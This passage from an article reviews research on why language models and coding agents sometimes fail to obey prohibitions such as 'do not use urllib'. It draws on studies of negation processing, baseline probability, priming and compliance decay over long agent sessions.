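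The review covered every reported failure but only 30 randomly chosen passes out of more than 1,400, so it checked for false alarms much more thoroughly than for missed violations. Tang reports no missed violations among the 30, but a sample that small could easily contain none even if the program had missed violations in several per cent of the passes. The true compliance rate may therefore be somewhat lower than 97 per cent.

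The models that audited the code were also too lenient. In runs audited by an Opus model, its verdict was more lenient than the scoring program's 29 times and stricter 11 times.

Tang wrote the paper alone, works at Tencent and ran every experiment through WorkBuddy, a Tencent coding product that may add its own instructions to each prompt. Tang discarded 18 files from one early batch because WorkBuddy had returned the same file for different tasks. The comparisons between formats should still hold because WorkBuddy handled every format the same way, but the absolute rates may not hold for other tools.

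### The ban on urllib

Because nearly all the failures concerned styling, Tang ran another experiment with eight new bans on server programs and Python tools. An Opus model attempted four tasks nine times each, with two of the bans in each task. The table includes the alternative Tang lists for each ban.

| Forbidden item | Alternative | Runs that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| `logging`, for recording events | `print` | 0 of 9 |
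| `BaseModel` from Pydantic, a data-checking library | Plain dictionaries | 0 of 9 |
| `async def`, for functions that can pause while others run | Ordinary functions | 0 of 9 |
| `pathlib`, for file paths | `os.path` | 0 of 9 |
| `configparser`, `json` and `yaml`, for reading structured files | Parsing by hand | 0 of 9 |
| Plain dictionaries for storage | Dataclasses | 0 of 9 |
| f-strings, for putting values into text | `.format` or `%` | 0 of 9 |
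| `urllib`, for web addresses and requests | Raw sockets | 9 of 9 |

(Tang's text says that six bans had no failures, but the results by task imply seven.)

The failures with `urllib` were all of one kind. `urllib` is a package in Python's standard library that contains several modules. `urllib.request` fetches a page, and `urllib.parse` splits a web address into parts such as the server's name and the path. The model fetched the page through a raw socket, a basic network connection, as the alternative required. But it used `urllib.parse` to take the address apart. A constructed example shows the pattern:

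```python
import socket
from urllib.parse import urlparse

parts = urlparse("http://example.com/prices")
connection = socket.create_connection((parts.hostname, 80))
```

This code breaks the literal wording of the ban, because `urllib.parse` is part of `urllib`. But a socket can replace only `urllib.request`, since it carries data between computers and can't split an address into parts. A reader who sees "no urllib" next to "use raw sockets" could reasonably conclude that the user wants to make the request by hand and doesn't care how the program reads the address. Tang also suggests that a ban on a whole package may be more error-prone than a ban on one specific function.

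The model's compliance with the other bans somewhat supports this narrower reading. The same programs had to avoid f-strings, which are very common in modern Python, and did so in all nine runs. In another task, the model parsed structured files by hand, which is more work than splitting a web address. If the model generally disregarded bans or preferred convenient functions, it would probably have failed there too.

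The other explanation is that `urlparse` is so common in programs of this kind that the model wrote it despite understanding the ban. Rewording the instruction to "do not import anything from urllib, including urllib.parse" would help to decide between the two. If the model then stopped using `urlparse`, it had originally misunderstood the scope of the ban. If it didn't stop, its default of using `urlparse` was too strong for the instruction to override. Tang did not run this test.

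Which reading is right depends on the user's reason for the ban. Importing `urllib.parse` is harmless if the user is a student who wants to learn how sockets work, but it makes the program unusable for a company whose automatic checks reject every import from `urllib`.

Both the nine failures and the successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, since they come from one model on one task with one ban. Even if the nine runs were independent, a model that broke the ban 28 per cent of the time would have no failures in about one experiment in twenty.

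### A ban on something the model would not have used

Tang suggests that the model obeyed seven of the bans because they did not oppose its defaults strongly enough. That may be true, but the study didn't measure the defaults. Tang judged in advance which constraints opposed them and did not run the tasks without the bans. If the model would have written `os.path` anyway, its compliance with the ban on `pathlib` is not evidence that it can follow bans. Explaining the failures by a strong default and the successes by a weak one is also circular unless someone measures the default separately.

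Let *b* be an item's baseline probability and *f* the probability that the model uses the item under a ban. Then:

suppression = *b* − *f*

In an invented example, a model uses one function in 60 per cent of its programs without a ban and in 3 per cent with one. It uses another function in 3 per cent of its programs with or without a ban. Both bans have a compliance rate of 97 per cent, but suppression is 57 percentage points for the first and zero for the second.

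Real baselines vary at least this much. In the library study by Twist and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku used NumPy for 165 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The model used scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, for only 5 of the 427 tasks whose reference solution did not use that library. A ban on scikit-learn in those 427 tasks would show almost perfect compliance even if the prompt left it out, so a ban on NumPy would be a better test of whether the model follows the instruction.

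Outside programming, *Don't Say It!* (2026) reports how often models comply both with and without a ban. The study used the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it or any of several related words. Without being told the forbidden words, the models happened to satisfy the rules in 25 to 34 per cent of their descriptions. With the ban, the share rose from 34.0 to 98.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and from 24.7 to 72.2 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with reasoning switched off. The ban prevented many violations by gpt-oss-20b, which the 72.2 per cent score alone would not show.

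Researchers can also ban techniques that the model has just used. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (2024) describes a procedure called denial prompting. A model solves a programming problem, and a second step identifies the techniques in the solution, such as recursion or a `for` loop. The researchers then forbid one of those techniques and ask for another solution, adding a ban each time they repeat the cycle. *CreativeBench* (2026) uses a related method, in which a model identifies the main techniques in an existing solution and writes six or seven cumulative constraints to block them. Both benchmarks were designed to measure creativity, but the same procedure could supply the baseline that Tang's study lacks.

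### Negative and positive instructions

Many people who write prompts believe that models follow "do not use X" less reliably than "use Y". The idea has some history behind it. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), a survey, cites several studies from 2022 in which models often failed to follow negated instructions, and some negations even lowered their performance. Tang makes the same suggestion for code, on the grounds that a ban requires the model to suppress an approach that is already active. (*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) looks for such a process inside a small model.)

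Tang did not test the suggestion, and the results fit it poorly. No run broke the restriction on dependencies, which was one of the ordinary constraints, and seven of the eight later bans also had no failures. One of the two styling rules that runs often broke was largely a positive instruction to use CSS Modules. Several other constraints that Tang expected to conflict with the default were also positive or exclusive, such as a rule to parse text only with regular expressions.

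Most of Tang's difficult constraints opposed the default, and many were also negative, so the study can't separate the two influences. An experiment with four conditions could. Suppose that a program can handle file paths only with `pathlib` or `os.path`, and that a run without instructions has shown the model to prefer `pathlib`. The four instructions would be:

| | Agrees with the default | Opposes the default |
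|---|---|---|
| Positive | "Use `pathlib`" | "Use `os.path`" |
| Negative | "Do not use `os.path`" | "Do not use `pathlib`" |

With only two options, the instructions in each column require the same program. A difference between the rows would therefore come from the wording, and a difference between the columns would come from the default. Models might struggle with a ban only when it names what they would otherwise write, in which case negative wording would cause trouble only in the right-hand column.

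No published study seems to have run all four conditions with libraries or functions in code. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) varies only the default by giving small models the same input and instructing them to do either the usual task or an unusual one. Other studies have varied the wording while keeping the requirement the same.

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often models break prohibitions in code. The study used 86 tasks from ten software projects in which coding agents read a file of standing instructions. It added one rule to each file, with varied wording, that the agent must place the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

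| Model | "Add the comment …" (%) | The same, with a reason (%) | "If you add or modify …" (%) | "Never add or modify … without …" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Claude Sonnet 5 followed the positive version about four times as often as the negative one. For Claude Opus 5, the seven-point difference was not statistically significant. Models presumably never write `# @tracked` unless asked, so every version went against the default equally, and the default can't explain the gap for Sonnet.

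Unlike an ordinary ban such as "do not use pandas", however, the negative version, "Never add or modify a function without the comment", is a double negative that requires the model to write something extra. The positive version also starts with the action that the developer wants. Tsuchida and colleagues used only one sentence for each style and caution that a gap between styles may come from the particular sentences. Still, their results show that wording can greatly affect how a recent model responds, which Tang's comparison of formats could not have revealed.

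A larger study of ordinary text shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of negative wording. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length, phrasing the request in several ways. The table gives average results for eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Instruction | Answers of the right length (%) |
|---|---|
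| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5 |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0 |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9 |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9 |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1 |

Most of the negative versions did worse, but the last two did about as well as the positive one. Both contain the phrase "exactly N words", which may have helped more than the negative wording hurt. Zhan and colleagues also tried a positive sentence that put the number at the end: "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." Across the nine models compared, compliance was 54.9 per cent with the original positive sentence and 36.7 per cent with this one. The first "avoid" version scored only slightly lower, at 33.8 per cent, so much of its disadvantage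 may come from the structure of the sentence.

In another of their tests, the answer had to contain a given keyword exactly once. Average compliance among six models was 77.4 per cent with a positive instruction and 44.3 per cent with an "avoid" instruction. But the additional failures came mainly from answers that left the keyword out, which means the models applied the prohibition too broadly rather than breaking it. When the answer had to be data in strict JSON format, the "avoid" version had the highest compliance, at 20.6 per cent compared with 13.1 per cent for the positive one.

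Models often obey simple bans on words. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on short essays with up to twelve constraints at a time. When given only one constraint, the models obeyed a ban on one word 98 per cent of the time, and an instruction to include certain words equally often. Across all numbers of constraints, they obeyed the ban 90 per cent of the time and included the required words 80 per cent of the time. When a prompt made incompatible demands by banning digits and requiring numbers, the models usually obeyed the ban.

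Models followed bans on using a letter much less often, with a success rate of 47 per cent when the ban was the only constraint. It is easy to write an essay without a particular word or without digits, but a fairly common letter appears in almost every sentence. All three instructions are negative, so their wording can't explain the difference. A better explanation is how often the model would otherwise use the banned item, although Vasileva did not measure this. Avoiding a letter also requires attention to the spelling of every word.

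Positive instructions that oppose a habit can be just as hard to follow as prohibitions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, contains instructions that contradict what models usually learn in the later stages of training. One group prohibits comments in code, while another makes a positive request for deliberately wrong answers. GPT-4.1 scored 82.9 per cent on the code and 30.8 per cent on the wrong answers, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 72.0 and 0 per cent. Claude Opus 4, with reasoning, did better on the wrong answers, scoring 90.3 per cent against 80.1 per cent on the code. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the two low scores on wrong answers suggest that rephrasing a prohibition as a positive request won't make a model follow it if the request still goes against its training.

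## What happens inside a model when a prohibition fails

A model that writes `import pandas` after the user has forbidden pandas may have gone wrong in one of three ways. It may not have processed the word "not", so the ban had the same effect as it would without that word. It may have been primed, meaning that naming pandas raised its probability more than the negation lowered it. Or the ban may have made pandas less probable, but not enough to keep it out of the program.

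The code looks the same in each case, but the probabilities that produced it differ. The table uses invented numbers for two items. Without a ban, a model would nearly always use one and rarely use the other.

| Explanation | Under a ban, if the baseline is 0.90 | Under a ban, if the baseline is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation not processed | No lower than 0.90 | No lower than 0.05 |
| Priming | Slightly above 0.90 | Well above 0.05, perhaps 0.40 |
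| Weak suppression | Lower, perhaps 0.50 | Close to zero |

If suppression is too weak, most failures should involve items the model was already likely to use. If the ban primes the model by naming the item, failures should also involve items the model would hardly ever have used, and a ban that doesn't name the item should prevent these failures. A model may also fail for different reasons on different prompts.

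### Whether models process "not"

Researchers test whether a model processes "not" by comparing its output for the same sentence with and without the word. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on six open models, using sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a …". The models preferred the right continuation for 92 to 97 per cent of the sentences without a negation but only 45 to 58 per cent of those with one.

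In 95 to 98 per cent of the pairs, adding the negation shifted probability from the original answer towards the right one. The shift was often too small to change which answer came first, which is why the scores above suggest that the models ignored "not".

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention. In each of a model's stacked layers, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the numbers at each position separately. In the later layers, attention favoured words that commonly go with the negated term, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". When the researchers stopped those layers from drawing on the earlier text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent.

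Recent commercial models also make errors with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" On questions they had answered correctly without the negation, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40 per cent. The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

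These rates probably overstate the difficulty. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. The questions also contain no instruction to avoid a word.

In Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, one component that helps to retrieve the answer gave 36.3 per cent of its attention to words like "Spain" when the question contained no negation. Under negation, that share fell to 8.6 per cent when the model changed its answer, but only to 17.2 per cent when it repeated it. In cases where the model had repeated its answer, Yoon and colleagues then doubled the changes that negation had made to 256 selected neurons. The model now repeated the answer in only 58.6 per cent of those cases, which would be expected if it had failed because negation suppressed the answer too weakly.

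They also trained the model to shift its preferences further when its original answer was more confident. On question types absent from the training data, the share of changed answers rose from 46.9 to 85.0 per cent. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, barely changed (80.2 to 80.4 per cent), so handling "not" better in questions did not improve its instruction-following in general.

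Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested real prohibitions in an older paper, *Forbidden Facts*. They asked Llama-2 models to complete factual statements truthfully in one word, without saying a forbidden word. When the forbidden word was the correct answer, the models' odds of giving it were on average more than 1,000 times lower than when the researchers forbade an irrelevant word, so the models were clearly processing the prohibition.

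Even an effect this large can leave a word likely. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. Dividing those odds by 1,000 gives 0.099 to 1, a probability of about 0.09. But if the word starts at a probability of 0.9999, the same division leaves it at about 0.91. A ban of constant strength would therefore work on most words but fail on the few that the model is almost certain to write.

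### How baseline probability affects failure

*Semantic Gravity Wells*, by the independent researcher Shailesh Rana, measures this relationship directly. Rana first published the study in January 2026, then found errors in the code and analysis and reran every experiment for a revised version. Summaries based on the first version may include claims about attention and priming that Rana later withdrew.

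The study tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 2,500 prompts that each call for a single word. They include idioms ("Spill the …"), facts ("The capital of France is …"), everyday knowledge and some surreal sentences. Another model answered each prompt without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept only the prompts where its answer matched that word. Qwen received every prompt in two forms. One asked for exactly one English word, and the other added an instruction not to use the expected word anywhere in the answer. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt that included the ban, 40,000 in total.

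Rana calls the baseline probability semantic pressure and writes it *P*₀. It is the probability that the first word of the answer is the forbidden one when no ban is present. It covers different capitalisations but excludes longer words, so "Paris" counts and "Parisian" does not. The following formula fits the results:

*p* = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × *P*₀), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the probability that an answer breaks the ban, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the baseline *P*₀ is 0.9, the number in brackets is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, so *p* is 0.39. A baseline of 0.5 gives 0.17, and a baseline of 0.1 gives 0.06.

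| Baseline probability | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban (%) | Formula at the middle of the range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1 | 11 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4 | 17 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9 | 27 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9 | 39 |

If Qwen had not processed the negation, about nine tenths of the answers in the last row would have broken the ban, but fewer than half that many did. Even at a baseline of 1, the formula gives a failure rate of only 45 per cent, so the ban still works more often than not.

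The formula closely fits the average rates in the five ranges but predicts single answers much less accurately, scoring 0.165 on a scale from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction). Two words with the same baseline can respond very differently to a ban.

### Suppression in successes and failures

To study what happens inside the model, Rana classified each prompt by the answer Qwen gives when it always outputs the most probable token. A prompt was a failure if that answer contained the forbidden word. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes.

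When the word's baseline probability was at least 0.8, the ban lowered it by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. When the baseline was below 0.2, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 0.02 in successes and raised it by 0.41 in failures. These changes nearly cancel out when averaged over all the prompts with baselines below 0.2. Most of these bans still counted as obeyed because the model was unlikely to use the word anyway.

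Rana counted a ban as a failure if the forbidden word remained the most probable answer and as a success if another answer overtook it, so some gap in suppression between the two was inevitable. That gap could have been as small as 0.10. For example, a word that started at a probability of 0.95 might fall to 0.45 in a success and 0.55 in a failure, so suppression would be 0.50 and 0.40. The measured gap was 0.71, which means that the ban removed nearly all of the word's probability in successes and left most of it in failures.

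The rise at low baselines largely follows from the definition, although Rana argues that it doesn't. A word that starts below 0.2 can hardly become the most probable answer unless its probability rises. It is more informative that such failures occurred at all, on 62 of 1,004 prompts. If bans only lowered the probability of the forbidden word, there would have been almost none.

### Tracing the difference through the layers

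Qwen has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. The model keeps a list of numbers for every position in the text, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Rana used three methods to examine this process.

The first method, the logit lens, makes the conversion early. It takes the numbers after each layer and calculates what the model would predict if it stopped there. Up to layer 21, the forbidden word had almost no probability in any condition. It emerged in layers 22 to 27, where successes and failures diverged. For words with a baseline of at least 0.8, the final probability in failures was 0.94 without the ban and 0.86 with it. In successes, it was 0.93 without the ban and 0.22 with it. (The lens follows only the word's first token, which can also begin other words, so 0.22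 is probably higher than the probability of the whole word.)

Direct logit attribution measures how much each layer's attention and feed-forward network contribute to a token's logit, the score it has before the model converts scores into probabilities. The logit is the sum of these contributions. At layer 27, again for words with high baselines, the feed-forward network added 9.7 to the forbidden word's score in successes and 12.4 in failures. Attention subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Without the ban, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups. Both parts therefore helped to suppress the word in successes, but the difference in the feed-forward network was about seven times as large. These figures don't translate directly into probabilities, because the scores of competing words may have changed too.

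Both methods only observe the model. Rana tested causes by intervening in it with activation patching. Rana ran 250 prompts with the ban and, at the position where the answer begins, replaced the activations at one layer with those from the run without the ban. Doing this at any layer up to 17 changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. In prompts where the ban had worked, it raised the probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27.

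Only the conversion to probabilities follows layer 27, so the replacement there just restores the prediction the model makes without a ban, which is not informative in itself. The replacement has no effect in early layers, but those layers may well process the ban at the position of the instruction, where later layers can still use it. The patching shows only that the effect reaches the answer's own position from about layer 18 onwards.

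In failures, the replacement lowered the forbidden word's probability, by up to 0.15 at layer 24. The ban had therefore made the word more probable, which fits priming. But the sample overstates how common this is, because Rana chose equal numbers of prompts from each range of baselines. A fifth of the sampled failures had a baseline below 0.2, compared with a tenth of all failures, and failures in that range nearly always involve a rise in the word's probability.

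### Priming, attention and base rates

Across all the prompts, the ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27.2 per cent of failures and 12.8 per cent of successes. This happened on 170 prompts that failed and about 240 that succeeded, so roughly 41 per cent of the prompts with a rise ended in failure, compared with 25 per cent of all prompts. Failure was therefore more likely when the probability rose, but most prompts with a rise still succeeded.

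The same comparison rules out a popular explanation, that the model fails because it fixes on the forbidden word and overlooks the negation. Qwen gave more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 89.6 per cent of failures, but also in 92.6 per cent of successes. Qwen failed on about 24 per cent of the prompts that showed this pattern, almost exactly its overall failure rate.

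The model may need to attend to the forbidden word to suppress it. Wang and colleagues divided the smallest Llama-2 chat model into 1,057 components and found that 35 of them were enough to produce the full suppression. Most of these were attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. The ten most important heads gave an average of 19.6 per cent of their attention to the forbidden word, compared with 0.9 per cent for the heads outside this group.

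These heads could also suppress the wrong word. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model correctly answered that the Golden Gate Bridge is in California 96.3 per cent of the time. This fell to 17.7 per cent when the prompt also described the model as an assistant "from California". The heads had reacted to a word that the prompt mentioned but did not forbid. Llama-2 is an old model, and Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have simpler mechanisms.

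Priming accounts for at most about a quarter of Qwen's failures. In another 39.9 per cent, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 but not by enough to prevent the failure. In the remaining 32.9 per cent, the probability fell by 0.1 or less, perhaps because the ban had little effect on the model, or because priming and suppression nearly cancelled out. We can't tell which from Rana's two conditions, because no prompt names the word without forbidding it. For the same reason, we can't be sure that naming the word caused the rises in probability, although that is the most obvious explanation.

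### The white bear experiment

Psychologists have found that people who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more often, an effect called ironic rebound. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each of its 5,000 prompts gives a topic and an instruction not to mention a certain word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The researchers measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token.

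The intervening text was of three kinds. Semantic text continued the topic. For example, after a ban on "sheep" in a passage about farm animals, it might mention cows and pigs. Syntactic text was grammatical but had little content. Repetition restated the surrounding text without the forbidden word. Rebound was generally strongest with semantic text and weakest with repetition.

Mann and colleagues measured rebound by comparing the banned word's probability with its probability after the longest intervening texts. A positive value shows that the word was more probable soon after the ban than much later, but not that it was more probable than if the prompt had never named it. A word might become less probable as any mention of it recedes, so "please mention sheep" could produce the same curve. The researchers also had prompts without the negation and defined a score for comparing them with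 the bans, but their main results on rebound use the comparison with long texts.

The abstract says that rebound intensifies with longer text, which is hard to reconcile with this measure. The measure is defined so that rebound averages zero after the longest texts. In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of text lengths.

The evidence on model size is also mixed. Mann and colleagues report that rebound was brief in smaller models and stronger in mid-sized ones. But in their statistical comparison, Bloom-560M, one of the smallest models, had more rebound than seven of the other eight. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 4.8 bits below Bloom-560M, about the same as Pythia-410M. (Each bit represents a doubling of probability.) The two largest models both have about 20 billion weights, but GPT-NeoX-20B had the most rebound of the nine, while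 GPT-OSS-20B was 11 bits lower and had the least, almost none.

Training may explain that contrast better than size does. GPT-NeoX-20B, GPT-2 Small and several of the others were never trained to follow instructions, so for these models "do not mention sheep" is just text containing the word "sheep". GPT-OSS-20B was trained to follow instructions. Mann and colleagues suggest that its exceptional result may come from a larger share of synthetic training data or from its architecture, but they did not test either idea.

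The study also measured log-probabilities without having the models write answers. A rise of 10 bits makes a word 1,024 times as probable, but a word that started at one in a billion would still have a probability of only about one in a million. A large rebound in log-probability could therefore have no visible effect on what a model writes.

Mann and colleagues looked for a mechanism by switching off attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. About 15 to 20 of its more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80 per cent of the rebound. Early layers mostly suppressed the forbidden word, while some heads in the middle layers amplified it. Rana found the divergence in the last six layers of Qwen, and *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) places the main effect of negation in layers 4 to 6 of that much smaller model. These locations can't be compared closely because the studies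 used different tasks and methods, but they give no reason to expect the same "negation circuit" in every model.

### Larger models and reasoning

Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger language models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, unless they had been trained to follow instructions (summarised in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, 2026). In the newer results from Yoon and colleagues, size did help within one family of instruction-trained models, Gemma 3. The model with 4 billion weights repeated its original answer in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for the 12-billion model and 37 per cent for the 27-billion model.

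Reasoning before answering seems to help models obey bans. In the Taboo experiments in *Don't Say It!*, gpt-oss-20b followed the rules in 72.2 per cent of its descriptions without reasoning and 97.4 per cent with it. With reasoning, its only errors were related forms of forbidden words, not the words themselves. Reasoning may have let the model notice a forbidden word and choose another before writing the description, but the experiment did not test how reasoning helped.

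The same study provides some evidence against a strong version of the priming explanation. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules in 91.2 per cent of cases when the prompt listed the forbidden words, and in 98.5 per cent when software blocked the forbidden tokens. The researchers also tried leaving the words out of the prompt and altering the model's internal numbers to steer it away from the forbidden concepts. The model then complied in only 55.7 per cent of cases, compared with 34.0 per cent without any intervention. Naming the words therefore worked much better than this kind of steering, despite any priming it caused.

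Reasoning also makes models more consistent in judgements that involve negation. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed that someone "should" or "should not" take an action in a moral dilemma, and counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action. Four small open models endorsed the action 24 per cent of the time with "should" and 77 per cent with "should not", so they rejected about three quarters of the statements in either form. Most commercial models were less sensitive to the wording, and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57 per cent less sensitive than the non-reasoning version. Elkins and Chun caution that they tested opinions about actions, not compliance with instructions, and that their scoring overstates endorsement.

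### From single words to code

The most general of these results is that a ban is harder to follow when the model was already likely to produce the forbidden item, and this should hold for code too. It supports Tang's suggestion that models obeyed most bans in code because the bans didn't strongly oppose their defaults.

The numbers in Rana's formula probably don't apply to code. For each of Rana's prompts, the forbidden word was the best answer, and a phrase like "Spill the …" has no good substitute for "beans". A programmer can usually replace a forbidden function with another that works equally well. The Opus model Tang tested, for example, avoided f-strings in all nine runs. If f-strings had a baseline probability of 0.9, the formula would put the probability of nine successes in a row at about 1 per cent (0.61⁹). Nobody measured that baseline, but the result suggests that a recent large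 model suppresses such habits more reliably than Qwen does.

Having a substitute may also matter inside the model. Zhou and colleagues found that models handle "not" partly by promoting an alternative, such as "solid" for "not gas", and they found signs of this more often than signs of direct suppression. "Do not use `pathlib`" also has an obvious alternative, `os.path`, but the ban on `urllib` failed at a step where it had none. The parallel between these bans and Zhou and colleagues' findings is speculative.

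A program also gives the model many chances to use a forbidden item, and the baseline changes from line to line. At the start of a file, dozens of libraries could follow `import`, but after `import pandas as`, the next token is almost certain to be `pd`. The crucial choice often comes at the import line, which resembles Rana's task because a single name settles it. But the answer in Rana's prompts came almost immediately after the ban, while a model writing code may first have written a plan or several functions, which also affect the probabilities.

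Rana, Mann and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and *Don't Say It!* forbade ordinary words rather than the names of libraries or functions. Bae and colleagues came closer to code by testing false removal notices, but those notices did not forbid anything.

An experiment on API names could start with a request to sort a table and a program that stops just after the word `import`. The researcher would measure the probability that `pandas` comes next under four versions of the prompt:

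| Addition to the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Measures the baseline |
| "An earlier version of this program used pandas." | Names the library without forbidding it |
| "Do not use pandas." | Names and forbids it |
| "Use only Python's standard library." | Forbids it without naming it |

If the probability were about the same with the second and third versions, the negation would have had little effect. If it were higher with "Do not use pandas" than with no addition, the ban would have primed the model. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 would show that the ban lowered the probability, but not enough. The fourth version is also a positive instruction and rules out every other external library, so a difference between it and the direct ban would not come from the name alone. If a model's developer doesn't provide token probabilities, a researcher could estimate them by sampling several hundred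 completions of each prompt.

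## Why compliance falls in long coding tasks

A ban on pandas applies to every line of a project, and a coding agent may write hundreds of lines across many files. A model that nearly always obeys the ban in a single function can still break it in a larger job because it has more opportunities to do so. Compliance may also fall because the model has many other instructions to follow, the ban appears far from the code being written, existing code already uses the forbidden pattern, or training rewarded working code whether or not it complied.

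### The arithmetic of repeated chances

Small chances of breaking a ban add up in the same way as small chances of a wrong library call. If a program has 20 independent places where pandas would be the natural choice, and the model has a 2 per cent chance of using it at each one, the probability of at least one breach is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

About one program in three would then break the ban, even though the model obeys it at 98 per cent of the places.

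The places in a real program, like real library errors, are not independent. One decision at the import line may settle the other 19, and a misreading of the ban's scope affects every place at once, as may have happened with `urllib.parse` in Tang's runs. In the extreme case, where a program breaks the ban at all 20 places or at none, the probability that it contains a breach is only 2 per cent. The average is 0.4 breaches per program whether or not the places are independent, but dependence concentrates them in fewer programs.

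### Compliance within a session

An agent adds a project's instruction file, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, to its prompt at the start of a session and keeps it there while it works (*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, 2026).

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used such a file to measure how compliance changes as an agent writes more code. The instruction, almost the same as the one Tsuchida and colleagues used, was to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, none of 1,669 functions contained the comment, so the model's default behavior can't explain any of the compliance. The table shows the main results, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

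| Task | Average functions per session | Functions with the comment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add an address for checking that the server works | 1.0 | 82.6 |
| Make a reusable button | 1.2 | 84.4 |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7 |
| Build an analytics page | 15.0 | 71.3 |
| Rework an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1 |

If long tasks only gave a model more chances to break the instruction, fewer sessions would be fully compliant, but the share of compliant functions would stay the same. That share was lower in all three long tasks, so something else must have contributed.

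On average, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6 per cent with each additional function. At this rate, a model with an 80 per cent chance of adding the comment to its first function would have a 64 per cent chance at the fifteenth. Compliance fell steeply on the analytics page and more slowly on the sidebar, but showed no overall trend on the login system. Models typically first omitted the comment at the fourth function. McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not set out to test it, so the finding needs independent replication.

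### How well agents obey project files

Voria and colleagues could check 2,053 instructions against the commits (saved sets of changes) to which they applied. Agents always followed 54.4 per cent of these instructions and never followed 37.3 per cent, so few had a compliance rate near the average of 59.8 per cent.

Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, so a perfect or zero score was easy to reach by chance. But 86.2 per cent of the instructions that applied to at least five commits also had a perfect or zero score. If agents had followed every instruction with a probability of 60 per cent, independently in each commit, fewer than a tenth of these instructions would have had such a score. Occasional slips are therefore a poor explanation for most of the failures in this sample.

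Some of the pattern probably comes from errors in the automatic checks. One of the researchers reviewed 94 checks and found that only 71.3 per cent implemented the instruction correctly. Faulty checks often treated an example in the instruction file as a literal requirement, which could make an agent appear to fail every time. Others passed any commit that contained no evidence of whether the agent had followed the instruction.

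One reason agents might never follow an instruction is that it opposes a strong default. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, measured defaults by rerunning tasks without the rule, although they assigned some labels by judgement. They gave 12 models 60 coding jobs, each with several rounds of requests and 25 to 35 rules. Overall compliance ranged from 72.1 per cent for StepFun-3.5 to 85.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Every model scored lower on rules that opposed the default than it did overall, by an average of 5.8 percentage points.

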